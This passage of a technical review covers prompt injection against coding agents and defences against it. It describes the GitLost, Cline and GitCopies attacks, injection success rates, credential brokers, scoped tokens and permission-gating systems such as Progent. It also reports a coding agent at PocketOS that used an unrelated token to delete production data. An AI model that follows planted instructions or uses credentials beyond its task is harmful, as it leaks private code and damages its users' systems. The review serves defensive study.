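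Noma, which sells access controls for agents, ran the demonstration in repositories under its own account, and the private file was a README in a test project. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, which is fair, because an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read every private repository. Companies that gave their agent access to a single repository were not exposed in this way. Cross wrote in September, in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (2026), that there were no confirmed cases of the attack being used outside the demonstration.

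GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available in November. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), agents have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. These protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows that give the agent direct write permission.

Read-only access protects against this kind of attack less than it seems to. The agent in GitLost changed nothing in the private repository; it only had to read one file there and write one comment elsewhere. If a separate job posted the agent's comments, it could still publish the same text unless something checked it first.

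### The Cline compromise

Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, was the target of a real attack. In December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to sort new issues in the project's public repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that anyone with a GitHub account could make this agent run commands through the text of a new issue.

The sorting agent didn't have the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but its job shared a store of saved build files with the release jobs that did. Someone who controlled the agent could put altered files in the store, wait for a release job to load them, and collect the credentials from that job. An inventory of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this risk, because the credentials belonged to a different job.

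| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness to Cline privately |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings after getting no answer, and Cline removes the agent within about half an hour |
| 17 February | Someone uses a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm |

According to Khan, another person found his test of the attack and used it against Cline to get the credentials. Cline tried to replace the credentials after Khan's article appeared but revoked the wrong npm token, so the stolen one still worked eight days later.

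The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. The attacker had added an installation step that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose skill marketplace had been full of malware a few weeks earlier. Cline's editor extension was not affected.

The damage was mild because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, though few people would want it installed without their permission. The attacker could just as easily have added a program that steals passwords. Some of the 4,000 downloads probably came from automated systems, so fewer developers may have been affected.

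A planted instruction can also harm people who never use the agent that reads it. In this case, only Cline's maintainers ran the issue-sorting agent, but everyone who installed the new version got the attacker's addition. Those users couldn't have protected themselves by being careful about what their own agents read.

### The GitCopies pages

The attacks on Copilot CLI, GitHub's workflows and Cline each had one target, but in December 2026 Unit 42 found an instruction that seemed to be aimed at any coding agent that found it. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* summarises Unit 42's report of 5 December, which describes 531 web domains that all served an identical file at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a web page.

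The planted instructions were presented as a skill called "Continuous Project Backups". An agent that followed them would connect the developer's project to a server run under the name GitCopies and upload every branch and tag, giving the server the project's entire committed history, including any passwords since deleted from the code. The instructions called for a new upload at the start and end of each session and after important changes, so the copy would stay up to date.

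This planted instruction was in plain sight, unlike most. The file contained no hidden text or role-play prompt, and it included sensible advice, such as never to commit secrets and to ask the user before changing an existing connection. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Самый вежливый вор кода* ("The most polite code thief"), refers to this courtesy. A filter for concealed text or threatening language would not flag the file, and a good engineer might make a backup before a risky change anyway.

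The file also contained an instruction for the agent to report whether the backup had worked. A developer who read that report could notice the backup, although people tend to skip lines like "backup completed".

No victim is known. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent has followed the instructions or how long the file had been online, and it hasn't connected to the GitCopies server. The purpose is unknown too, but there are good reasons for suspicion:

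- Somebody registered the GitCopies domain on 1 November 2026, about a month before Unit 42 saw the file.
- Of the 523 domains with a recorded server address, 521 were in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider, which points to a single operator or a shared tool.
- The sites were mostly parked, newly registered or gambling domains, an odd place for a backup company to look for customers.
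- The file stated that the server's login "does not protect repository reads or writes".

If that last statement is true, anyone who found an uploaded project could read it, so even an honest operator would expose its users' code.

The choice of sites probably limits the danger. Only 20 of the 531 domains were in a list of the million most popular websites, and a coding agent has little reason to visit a parked gambling site. But the operator could easily put the same file on a busier site.

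### How often models resist

Models have become better at refusing planted instructions, but published results vary widely by model and task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest public test, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once.

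Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no attack succeeded in its coding tests, even with 200 attempts. But when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% worked within 200.

All these models have newer successors, which may do better. But in Adversa's October 2026 test, one of the models available in a mainstream coding agent still followed planted instructions half the time. A perfect score in a model maker's own tests also can't rule out an attack the testers didn't think of.

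#### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The agent resists one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and it resists all of *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is what remains:

`P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

The table gives this chance for several success rates. The middle two rates are the lowest and highest in the competition, and the last is the weakest model's rate in Adversa's test.

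| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If an agent resists 99.5% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 39.4% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker can easily make that many attempts through a public issue tracker, unless someone notices the strange issues and blocks the account.

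Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test, built by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38.2% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99.2% for a hundred, which is much too high. This is probably because the model is weak in some situations and strong in others. Repeated attempts soon succeed where it is weak but keep failing where it is strong, so the average success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

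Attackers can also learn from their failures, as Levi did by changing the wording, which raises their chance of success. A fixed set of test attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against a patient attacker.

The formula also describes someone trying repeatedly to get into one company. A page like the GitCopies file works differently, because many agents may each read it once and the operator doesn't care which of them obey. The relevant figure is then the expected number of successes, *n* × *p*. If 10,000 agents with access to private code read such a page and 0.5% follow it, the operator gets about 50 repositories.

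## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

No model resists every planted instruction, so companies also need defences that still work after an agent has obeyed one. They can keep passwords and keys where the agent can't read them, and send its requests through a credential broker, a separate service that adds the key after the request has left the agent. They can also replace long-lived keys with tokens that expire within minutes and permit very few actions.

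### Where credentials usually sit

Most developers' machines store keys in several places that the agent can read. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) lists `.env` files, MCP settings, chat transcripts and shell history. Dodds sells a credential broker, but anyone can check these places on their own laptop.

| Place | Typical example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
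| Prompt | A key that the user pastes into the chat | The model, its provider and anyone who opens the saved transcript |
| Environment variable | A cloud key set in the terminal | Programs started from that terminal, including the agent's commands |
| Configuration file | A `.env` file or `~/.aws/credentials` | Any program running under the developer's account |
| Plugin settings | A token in an MCP server's settings | The plugin and any program that can open the file |
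| Tool output | A token that a script prints | The model, its provider and anyone who sees what the agent does with it |
| Log | A request recorded together with its key | Anyone with access to the log, sometimes including an outside logging company |

GitGuardian (2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Wiz disclosed in Amazon Q, an AI extension for VS Code. The extension started any MCP server listed in a project's settings without asking the developer. If the project came from an attacker, the attacker's server inherited live Amazon cloud keys from the developer's environment variables. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

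Secrets often get into tool output and logs through careless code, as with the skills that print their tokens. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found some that leaked login tokens, API keys and plaintext passwords.

A key in a forgotten file can also lead to damage without an attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when a credential didn't work. According to Dodds, the agent found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume with the company's production data. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it allowed any operation. PocketOS lost about three months of customer data until its hosting provider restored it from backups.

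#### Secrets in MCP configuration files

Setup guides for MCP servers often tell users to put a key directly into a settings file or a command. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) gives examples from official servers. Grafana's settings have a line for the token, and Stripe's secret key goes into the command that starts the server.

Some people then publish these files by accident. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid.

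In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid credentials, and keys for three web search and scraping services made up another 34%. A thief with a search key can mostly just run up the owner's bill. Another 14%, or about 300, were PostgreSQL connection strings, which are more worrying because they usually contain both the database's address and its password.

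These figures cover only files on public GitHub, not the same kinds of files on private machines, where an agent or a malicious plugin could read them.

### A brokered request, step by step

Kenney and colleagues describe a broker called Corvic Security Vault, which their employer, Corvic AI, sells. Suppose a developer asks an agent to look up the details of their GitHub account. With a full broker, the request goes through four steps:

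1. The agent names a connector, here the one for GitHub, and the request it wants to make. A connector is a stored record of a service's address and login method. The agent sees its name but not the key.
2. The broker checks the request against a policy, which might allow the agent to read account details but not to delete a repository.
3. The broker adds the key and sends the request to GitHub.
4. The broker removes any credentials from GitHub's reply and passes the rest to the agent.

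The key never enters the context, so the model can't repeat it. The last step is necessary because some services return credentials, such as a new token after a login request.

Kenney and colleagues tested whether the vault kept the key hidden and sent it only to the right address. They did not test the cleaning of replies or the much more detailed policy check that they recommend. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a research prototype that includes all four steps. The prototype's policy can limit a request to one address, one method and a fixed format.

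CapSeal also rejects requests in which the agent supplies its own login details. Without this rule, a planted instruction could include the attacker's key for an approved service, and the agent could upload files to the attacker's account there.

### Tests of brokers

Kenney and colleagues divide credential theft into five stages:

1. Someone puts a key into a prompt, file or setting.
2. Copies spread to the context, logs and the agent's memory.
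3. A planted instruction or an ordinary error leads the agent to reveal or misuse the key.
4. The key permits a harmful action.
5. The thief keeps using the key elsewhere.

A broker can prevent the first two stages by keeping the key out of everything the agent can read, but it doesn't prevent the fourth, because an agent can request a harmful action without seeing the key.

The researchers ran two experiments in the product's sandbox on 27 September 2026. One used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 probes came out as expected:

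- They found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs often store credentials.
- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that made it had no key.
- Three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, showed no sign of a key.
- OpenAI's server rejected a request for lack of a login, so the vault had not attached the GitHub key to it.
- The sandbox could not reach the internal addresses from which cloud providers give credentials to programs.

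The FRED connector leaked nothing, but it didn't work because the vault put the key in the request's header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The researchers scored this separately as a configuration error.

The product did what its maker described in a small number of ordinary cases. This is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack, because the maker's own staff ran the tests and nobody tried to trick the vault. For example, they did not test redirects, in which an approved address forwards a request to another server. A broker that followed the redirect with the key still attached would leak the key to that server.

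Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the key directly. In scripted tests, prompts designed to extract a web service's key succeeded every time against both and never against CapSeal. Their other security tests are less informative because none of the three systems leaked an SSH key or allowed unauthorised use of a credential.

Kenney and colleagues did not measure how much their vault slows requests. CapSeal added very little delay in tests on a local machine. The median web request took 0.309 milliseconds with CapSeal and 0.160 without it, and an SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds instead of 7.470. A model often takes seconds to produce its next tool call, so a developer would not notice the difference.

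*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar broker in a healthcare setting. An audit there had found keys in shell settings, `.env` files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The new design runs each agent in one container and keeps the keys in another. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys.

### Shorter-lived and narrower tokens

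How much an attacker can do with a token depends on how long it lasts and what it allows. Take a developer with 25 repositories who asks an agent to explain a bug in one of them. The developer could give the agent, or its broker, either of these tokens:

| | 90-day token for all repositories | 15-minute read token for one |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 25 | 1 |
| Actions | Reading and changing | Reading |
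| Lifetime | 129,600 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Repositories × minutes | 3,240,000 | 15 |
| A thief finds it in a log an hour later | It works for almost 90 more days | It has expired |
| A planted instruction asks for code from another private repository | The request succeeds | GitHub refuses |
| A planted instruction asks for code from the same repository | The request succeeds | The request succeeds |

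The first token exposes 216,000 times as much by the rough measure in the fourth row. This ratio exaggerates the benefit of a short lifetime, because an attacker's script that is waiting for the token can copy a repository in seconds.

A short token lifetime helps most when someone finds the token later in a log, transcript or old commit. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A short-lived token stops working even if nobody notices the leak.

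During those 15 minutes, the token's narrow scope provides the protection. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested this with five small language models on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments. After a model had read a planted instruction, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted it once with a broad token and once with a token limited to the task.

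Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action with the broad token, while none did with the narrow token. The models were just as compromised with the narrow token, since they made the same requests, but the service refused the harmful ones.

The zero follows almost automatically from the design, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it was outside the task's permissions, and the narrow token blocked exactly those actions. The more informative result is that the narrow token didn't block any of the 2,463 legitimate requests the models made after reading planted instructions. But Hagverdiyev set the permissions for each task in advance, which is much harder when nobody knows exactly what the agent will need.

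### Delegated identity

If an agent uses a developer's own token, the service's logs show the agent's actions as the developer's. Token exchange can distinguish between them. It is an extension of OAuth, a standard for giving a program access to an account without revealing the password.

The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which issues tokens. The server returns a new token that identifies the user in one field and the agent in another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the service that receives this token can then verify who is acting and for whom. A company could see in its logs that an agent deleted a file on a particular employee's behalf, and could cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

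The new token can also be narrower than the user's, but the standard doesn't ensure this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that when one agent passes work to another, token exchange can record each step without reducing the permissions. A token that lets an agent read documents and send email also doesn't prohibit emailing those documents to an outsider.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broker of about 160 lines of Python to fix the first problem. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that can't grant more access than the previous one. The broker blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded without it, including token theft and sub-agent takeover. A hijacked agent could still do whatever its own token allowed.

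Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A safer kind also requires a signature from a private key on the client's machine, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes keeping such keys in the computer's security chip, where programs can use them but not copy them. Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the design.

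### The MCP authorization rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), published on 28 July, contains the current rules for controlling access to MCP servers. Support for them is optional. Remote servers that follow them use OAuth, with three important restrictions:

- The agent's framework must specify which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens intended for any other. This single intended recipient is the token's audience.
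- A server must not pass the token it receives on to another service.
- The framework should request only the access it needs. If the server refuses a request for lack of permission, the framework can ask for more.

The audience check protects users from a dishonest server. Without it, the server's operator could take a user's token and try it on other services.

When the framework requests more access, it is supposed to include everything it requested before, so the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. By the end of a long session, the agent's token may therefore cover every permission its tasks required.

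Under the rules, local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of using this process. In practice, the key often goes into the MCP settings file, where the agent's shell may be able to read it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Many remote servers have no access control. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Some of these probably offer only public information, but one was an internal customer database from which anyone could retrieve over 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

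### AWS credentials inside the sandbox

Even a well-built sandbox can fail to protect a company's credentials if they are inside it with the agent. The security firm BeyondTrust reported such a case on 28 September 2026 involving Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that Amazon's cloud company, AWS, provides for running agents.

AgentCore can run an agent's code in a sandbox called Code Interpreter. If the customer attaches a role to the sandbox, the code inside gets temporary AWS credentials with that role's permissions. BeyondTrust found that a helper program for installing software packages didn't check package names properly, so a specially written name could make the sandbox run an attacker's command and reveal the credentials.

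The attack required a vulnerable version of the helper, a package name the attacker could influence, and a role attached to the sandbox. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the name could come from a file in an untrusted repository. The damage depended on what the role allowed. The attacker's actions could look like ordinary activity in AWS's logs.

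*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that AWS fixed the flaw in April, then released a second fix in July after BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia found a way around the first. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass model-written package names to the helper.

The sandbox's isolation held and the credentials were temporary, but the attacker still read them. Without an attached role, there would have been no AWS credentials to steal. BeyondTrust recommends attaching a role only when the code needs AWS, and giving it as few permissions as possible.

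Ten days later, Zenity Labs published another attack on AgentCore. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that someone who could chat with one public agent could get its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to the source code, private conversations and stored API keys of every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. AWS has since reduced the default role's permissions, though it doesn't consider the problem a vulnerability. Moving keys into a separate store does little to protect them if the agent's own identity can read all of it.

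### What a broker doesn't protect

A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the access the key gives. In GitLost, the agent published a private file without anyone stealing a credential, and a broker with the same permissions would have sent the same requests. Kenney and colleagues rate the risk of someone finding a credential in the agent's environment at 20 out of 25 without their vault and 4 with it. The risk from connectors with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but it makes sense that the vault reduces the first risk more than the second.

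At PocketOS, a broker could have kept the token out of the unrelated file where the agent found it. But an agent given a connector with the same permissions could still have deleted the volume.

A broker also doesn't protect source code that the agent is allowed to read. It may even provide a way to send the code out, because a connector that can post GitHub comments can include source code in them.

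The broker protects a key only if the agent has no other copy. A developer who moves a GitHub token into the broker has to delete it from `.env` files and plugin settings, and log out of GitHub's command-line tool. Otherwise, the agent can bypass the broker.

On a laptop, the broker also has to distinguish the agent from other programs. A malicious plugin running under the same account can't read a key in the security chip, but it can send the broker a request to use that key. Ganesan proposes that the broker accept requests only from programs it started, but acknowledges that some operating systems can't reliably verify whether it started a given program.

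### The risks and costs of relying on one service

A broker collects many keys in one place, so a single break-in could expose all of them. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for their hosted applications and advised them to replace their keys. Jin and colleagues call CapSeal's broker "a high-value target" and suggest running it in a protected area of the processor.

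Keys scattered across laptops are also risky, and a central service makes them easier to find and revoke. For a company with many agents, a well-guarded broker is probably safer. But a broker outage could stop every agent at once, and developers who have experienced one may start keeping a spare key in a `.env` file.

An outside broker may also see much more than keys. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers that forward agents' requests to model providers and attach the provider's key. The router receives the whole request, including any source code in the context. The agent can't tell whether a reply came from the provider, so a dishonest router operator could insert a command that the agent would run on the developer's machine.

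The main drawback for developers is the work of setup and maintenance. Each service has its own login method, and one wrong setting broke the FRED connector. Many existing tools read keys from a file or environment variable. CapSeal runs SSH commands itself instead of letting the agent use the developer's SSH connection, so developers would have to change their workflows. Someone also has to decide what each connector may do and update the rules as the work changes.

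Brokers have no common standard yet, so a company that changes products may have to repeat much of this work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review from November, still lists brokers as an open research direction. It also notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions.

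## Granting only the permissions a task needs

A broker or a narrow token helps only if somebody knows which permissions to allow. The permissions an agent needs change as it works, so a fixed set is either too broad or repeatedly interrupts the agent.

Several research designs adjust an agent's permissions to each task. Most of them enforce the limits outside the model, because models don't reliably obey a written list of permitted tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested such a list, which named each permitted tool and prohibited the rest. It also tested a proxy that hid the forbidden tools and checked each call, and the proxy cut unauthorised calls to zero.

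### The excess in a request for a summary

The assistant from the earlier example summarises the open issues of one public GitHub repository, A. It needs two read-only tools, such as `list_issues` and `read_issue`, but its token allows it to use about 40.

In the worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, the developer can open 50 repositories, 48 of them private. The table counts each tool on each repository as one operation and shows how the excess shrinks as the permissions narrow.

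| What the assistant may use | Operations allowed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 tools on all 50 repositories | 2,000 | 1,998 |
| The 24 read-only tools on all 50 repositories | 1,200 | 1,198 |
| The two issue tools on all 50 repositories | 100 | 98 |
| The two issue tools on repository A | 2 | 0 |

A list of permitted tool names can restrict access only as far as the third row, where the assistant can still read the issues of 48 private repositories. Those issues may describe unfixed security holes. The restriction in the last row requires a rule that also covers a call's arguments, which are the values the assistant fills in, such as the repository's name.

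### Progent: a policy for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Its inputs are the user's request, the list of tools and, as the work goes on, the results of each call. It works like this:

1. A model writes a policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything a stranger could have written.
2. When the agent makes a tool call, a program compares it with the policy. Rules that forbid a call come first, then rules that allow one, and the program blocks any call that matches no rule.
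3. A blocked call returns an error message, so the agent can try something else.
4. After a call, a model may propose a new policy based on what the agent has learned.
5. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, works out whether the new policy would allow anything the old one did not. If not, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

For the issue summary, the policy needs two rules:

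```
allow list_issues when repo = "A"
allow read_issue when repo = "A"
```

If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the test in step 5 is:

`accept the new policy P′ automatically if A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

If one of the issues contains a planted instruction to read a private repository, the policy blocks the resulting call. The instruction might also lead the model that updates the policy to propose a rule allowing access to that repository, but the solver would detect that the rule expands permissions and hold it for approval.

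Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, that share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

The solver contributed nothing to those main results because the researchers had set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first policy provided most of the protection, cutting attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

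Only 6% of policy updates expanded permissions, so a reviewer would have little to do. But a reviewer who approves nearly everything, as many users do with permission prompts, is no stricter than the automatic setting. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points to the same weakness, that planted text in a tool's result could lead the update step to loosen the limits.

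Progent checks tool calls against its policy without using a model, but it does use one to update the policy. After each tool call, it prompts a model to decide whether the policy might need changing and, if so, prompts it again to write the new version. This can add two model calls for every tool call.

Progent's successors mostly change how people or models write the rules. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules that must work across many tasks, and a program enforces them. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies them before use. *Agenra* (2026) is a language for permission rules that can depend on what the agent has already done.

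### SkillScope: limits inside a skill

A skill can add steps that the user never asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for analysing repositories that also reads local environment files, which may contain secret keys, and sends its report to an outside address. Both steps are fine if the user asked for a report on the whole setup and wanted it shared, but they exceed what the task needs if the user only wanted a summary on their own screen.

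The researchers call an action *a* over-privileged for a request *p* if the request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it:

`over-privileged(a, p) = not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)`

SkillScope takes a skill as input and returns an edited version:

1. It maps the steps in the skill's instructions and scripts, and how they depend on one another.
2. A model compares each step with the skill's stated purpose and marks the suspicious ones.
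3. A model writes realistic requests that would lead the agent to a suspicious step. SkillScope runs the skill on each request twice, with the step and without it.
4. A model judges whether the request authorised the step, and whether the task still succeeded without it.
5. SkillScope puts a condition in front of each over-privileged step, so that the agent takes it only when the user's request calls for it.

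SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a hand-labelled set of 200, and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or 9.6%. That is about three times the share that Chen and colleagues found leaking credentials, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because a skill counts as over-privileged if it runs a needless command, even when nothing leaks.

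The added conditions prevented 88.56% of the over-privileged actions in the test, and the agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks. When the actions were deleted instead, the agent could complete only 144 of them, because many of the same actions were necessary for other requests. The analysis and editing used about 46,700 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per skill, and a marketplace would run them once per version.

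The conditions are mostly sentences in the skill's instructions, so they work only if the agent's model follows them. After the edits, 13 of 95 skills still took over-privileged actions, partly because the model missed a condition in a long text. Wu and colleagues did not measure attack success, but a planted instruction that fools the model could presumably also make it ignore a condition. SkillScope is therefore better suited to careless skills than to an agent under attack. It also does not change the agent's own access, so the GitHub token in the issue summary would still allow 1,998 excess operations.

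### Causal gating: hiding risky tools until the next step needs them

Progent lets the agent attempt a forbidden call and then blocks it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose removing the tool from the agent's menu, so that there is nothing to attempt. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk level and any approvals it requires. Before each step, the gate takes the current facts and the goal, and chooses which tools to show:

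1. It looks for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads to the goal.
2. It picks out the tools that could come next in that chain.
3. It hides any medium- or high-risk tool whose approvals are missing.
4. If this leaves nothing, it shows the least risky tool that can obtain a missing approval. If no tool can, it stops and asks for help.

The score adds up the cost and risk of every tool in the chain:

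`score = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk`

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and the setting λ determines how far the gate will go out of its way to avoid risk. The rule in step 3 is:

`visible tools = {t in the next step : risk(t) is low, or approvals(t) ⊆ known facts}`

During the issue summary, the assistant would have access to `list_issues` and then `read_issue`, but never to a tool that makes changes. A planted instruction to open a pull request would fail because the assistant would have no tool for it. However, the contracts don't restrict arguments, so the assistant could still list the issues of any of the 50 repositories. That leaves 49 excess operations at each step.

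Iyer and Babu tested the gate on their own benchmark, with a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could:

| Tools the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% |
| Tools needed next, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Tools needed next, with the gate (λ = 2) | 0% | 100% |
| Tools needed next, with the gate (λ = 0.5) | 0% | 89% |

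With seven real models, the gate again cut successful attacks from 25% to zero. It used about 17% more tokens than the same filter without a gate, mainly because obtaining approvals took extra steps.

The attack success rate of zero is nearly guaranteed, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The 25% rate also reflects the benchmark's design, because 20 of the 80 attack tasks offered a dangerous shortcut. In a more useful experiment, the planted text could forge an approval, and the attack success rate went back up to 25%.

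The design's safety therefore depends on the contracts. In the benchmark, the tool that reads an email also produces the fact that counts as approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu treat such tools as trustworthy sources of approval, but a company that copied this contract would let its agent delete any email the agent had opened.

### Elastic least privilege: extra access at a price

The October 2026 proposal by Parkinson and colleagues lets the agent's permissions grow and shrink as it plans. People first set three limits:

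- The baseline is the access the agent always has.
- The envelope is the most it can get without a change of policy.
- The ceiling is a list of things it must never have, including certain combinations.

In the example, the baseline allows the agent to read issues in repository A and one other public repository. The agent therefore needs no extra permission to write the summary. With two tools and two repositories, the excess is only two operations.

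Anything beyond the baseline is a temporary loan, and the agent pays for it from a budget that slowly refills. The component that issues credentials takes a request for access and decides as follows:

1. It refuses the request if it would break the ceiling or go beyond the envelope.
2. It works out what the agent's extra access would cost per minute if it granted the request.
3. If the budget could cover ten minutes at that rate, it issues a temporary credential. If not, it asks the agent's owner.
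4. It withdraws the access when the loan expires, when the agent returns it or when the budget runs out.

The cost per minute is:

`cost = s × Σ (h × w)`

Here *w* is the power of each extra permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session.

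The main combination the system forbids is Willison's three conditions for data theft. A session that has read a stranger's text meets one of them, so *s* is 1.5. If it meets two, *s* is 3. The system always refuses access that would meet the third, even if the agent has since given up the access that met one of the others, because what the agent read is still in its context.

When the developer then asks for a fix to a failing build, the agent sees that read access to the code in repository A costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access costs 12. In the example, it reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six more and returns both permissions. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

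The agent has a reason to save its budget, since it can't keep working once the budget runs out, but a model may not act on this. Yang and colleagues found that many models choose more powerful tools than they need. Labels showing each tool's power, combined with instructions, reduced this in one model, so showing the agent how much of its budget each choice would use might also help.

The example also includes an attack in which an instruction planted in an issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories, but the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling blocks the pull request that would have published the code.

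These numbers come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. They have not tested the design with a real model, so there are no figures for attack success, task success or overhead. The budget also protected very little in the simulated attack. It limits how long the agent keeps extra access, but the agent had access to each private repository for at least 11 minutes, and copying one takes seconds.

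The protection came mainly from the ceiling, which works only if someone has labelled every route out of the session. The system would miss a route opened by a spare key in a `.env` file, because it can only count access that it issued itself. The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. For example, a developer who wants to move private code into a public repository needs the owner to make an exception.

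### Data-flow rules

Suppose the developer instead asks the assistant to summarise a private repository's open issues for the team and to answer a customer's question on a public issue. The assistant now needs to read private issues and post a public comment. The customer's question contains a planted instruction to include the details of any unfixed security bugs in the answer.

Tool permissions won't stop an assistant from leaking source code or credentials in a comment it is allowed to post. A Progent policy could specify which repository the assistant reads and which issue it comments on, but it has to leave the wording of the comment open. The assistant can therefore copy what it read in the repository into the comment using only permitted calls.

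Data-flow rules attach a label to each piece of information that lists who may read it. If the assistant combines several pieces, only people who may read all of them may read the result. The rule for sending is:

`allow send(text, recipient) only if audience(recipient) ⊆ readers(text)`

Only the team may read the private issues, but anyone can read a public comment, so the rule blocks the comment even if the assistant has paraphrased the bug reports. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticizes filters that check only outgoing text because they can miss such paraphrases. The paper's checker keeps a list of the records the agent has read, so it can catch both paraphrases and coded references.

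#### CaMeL

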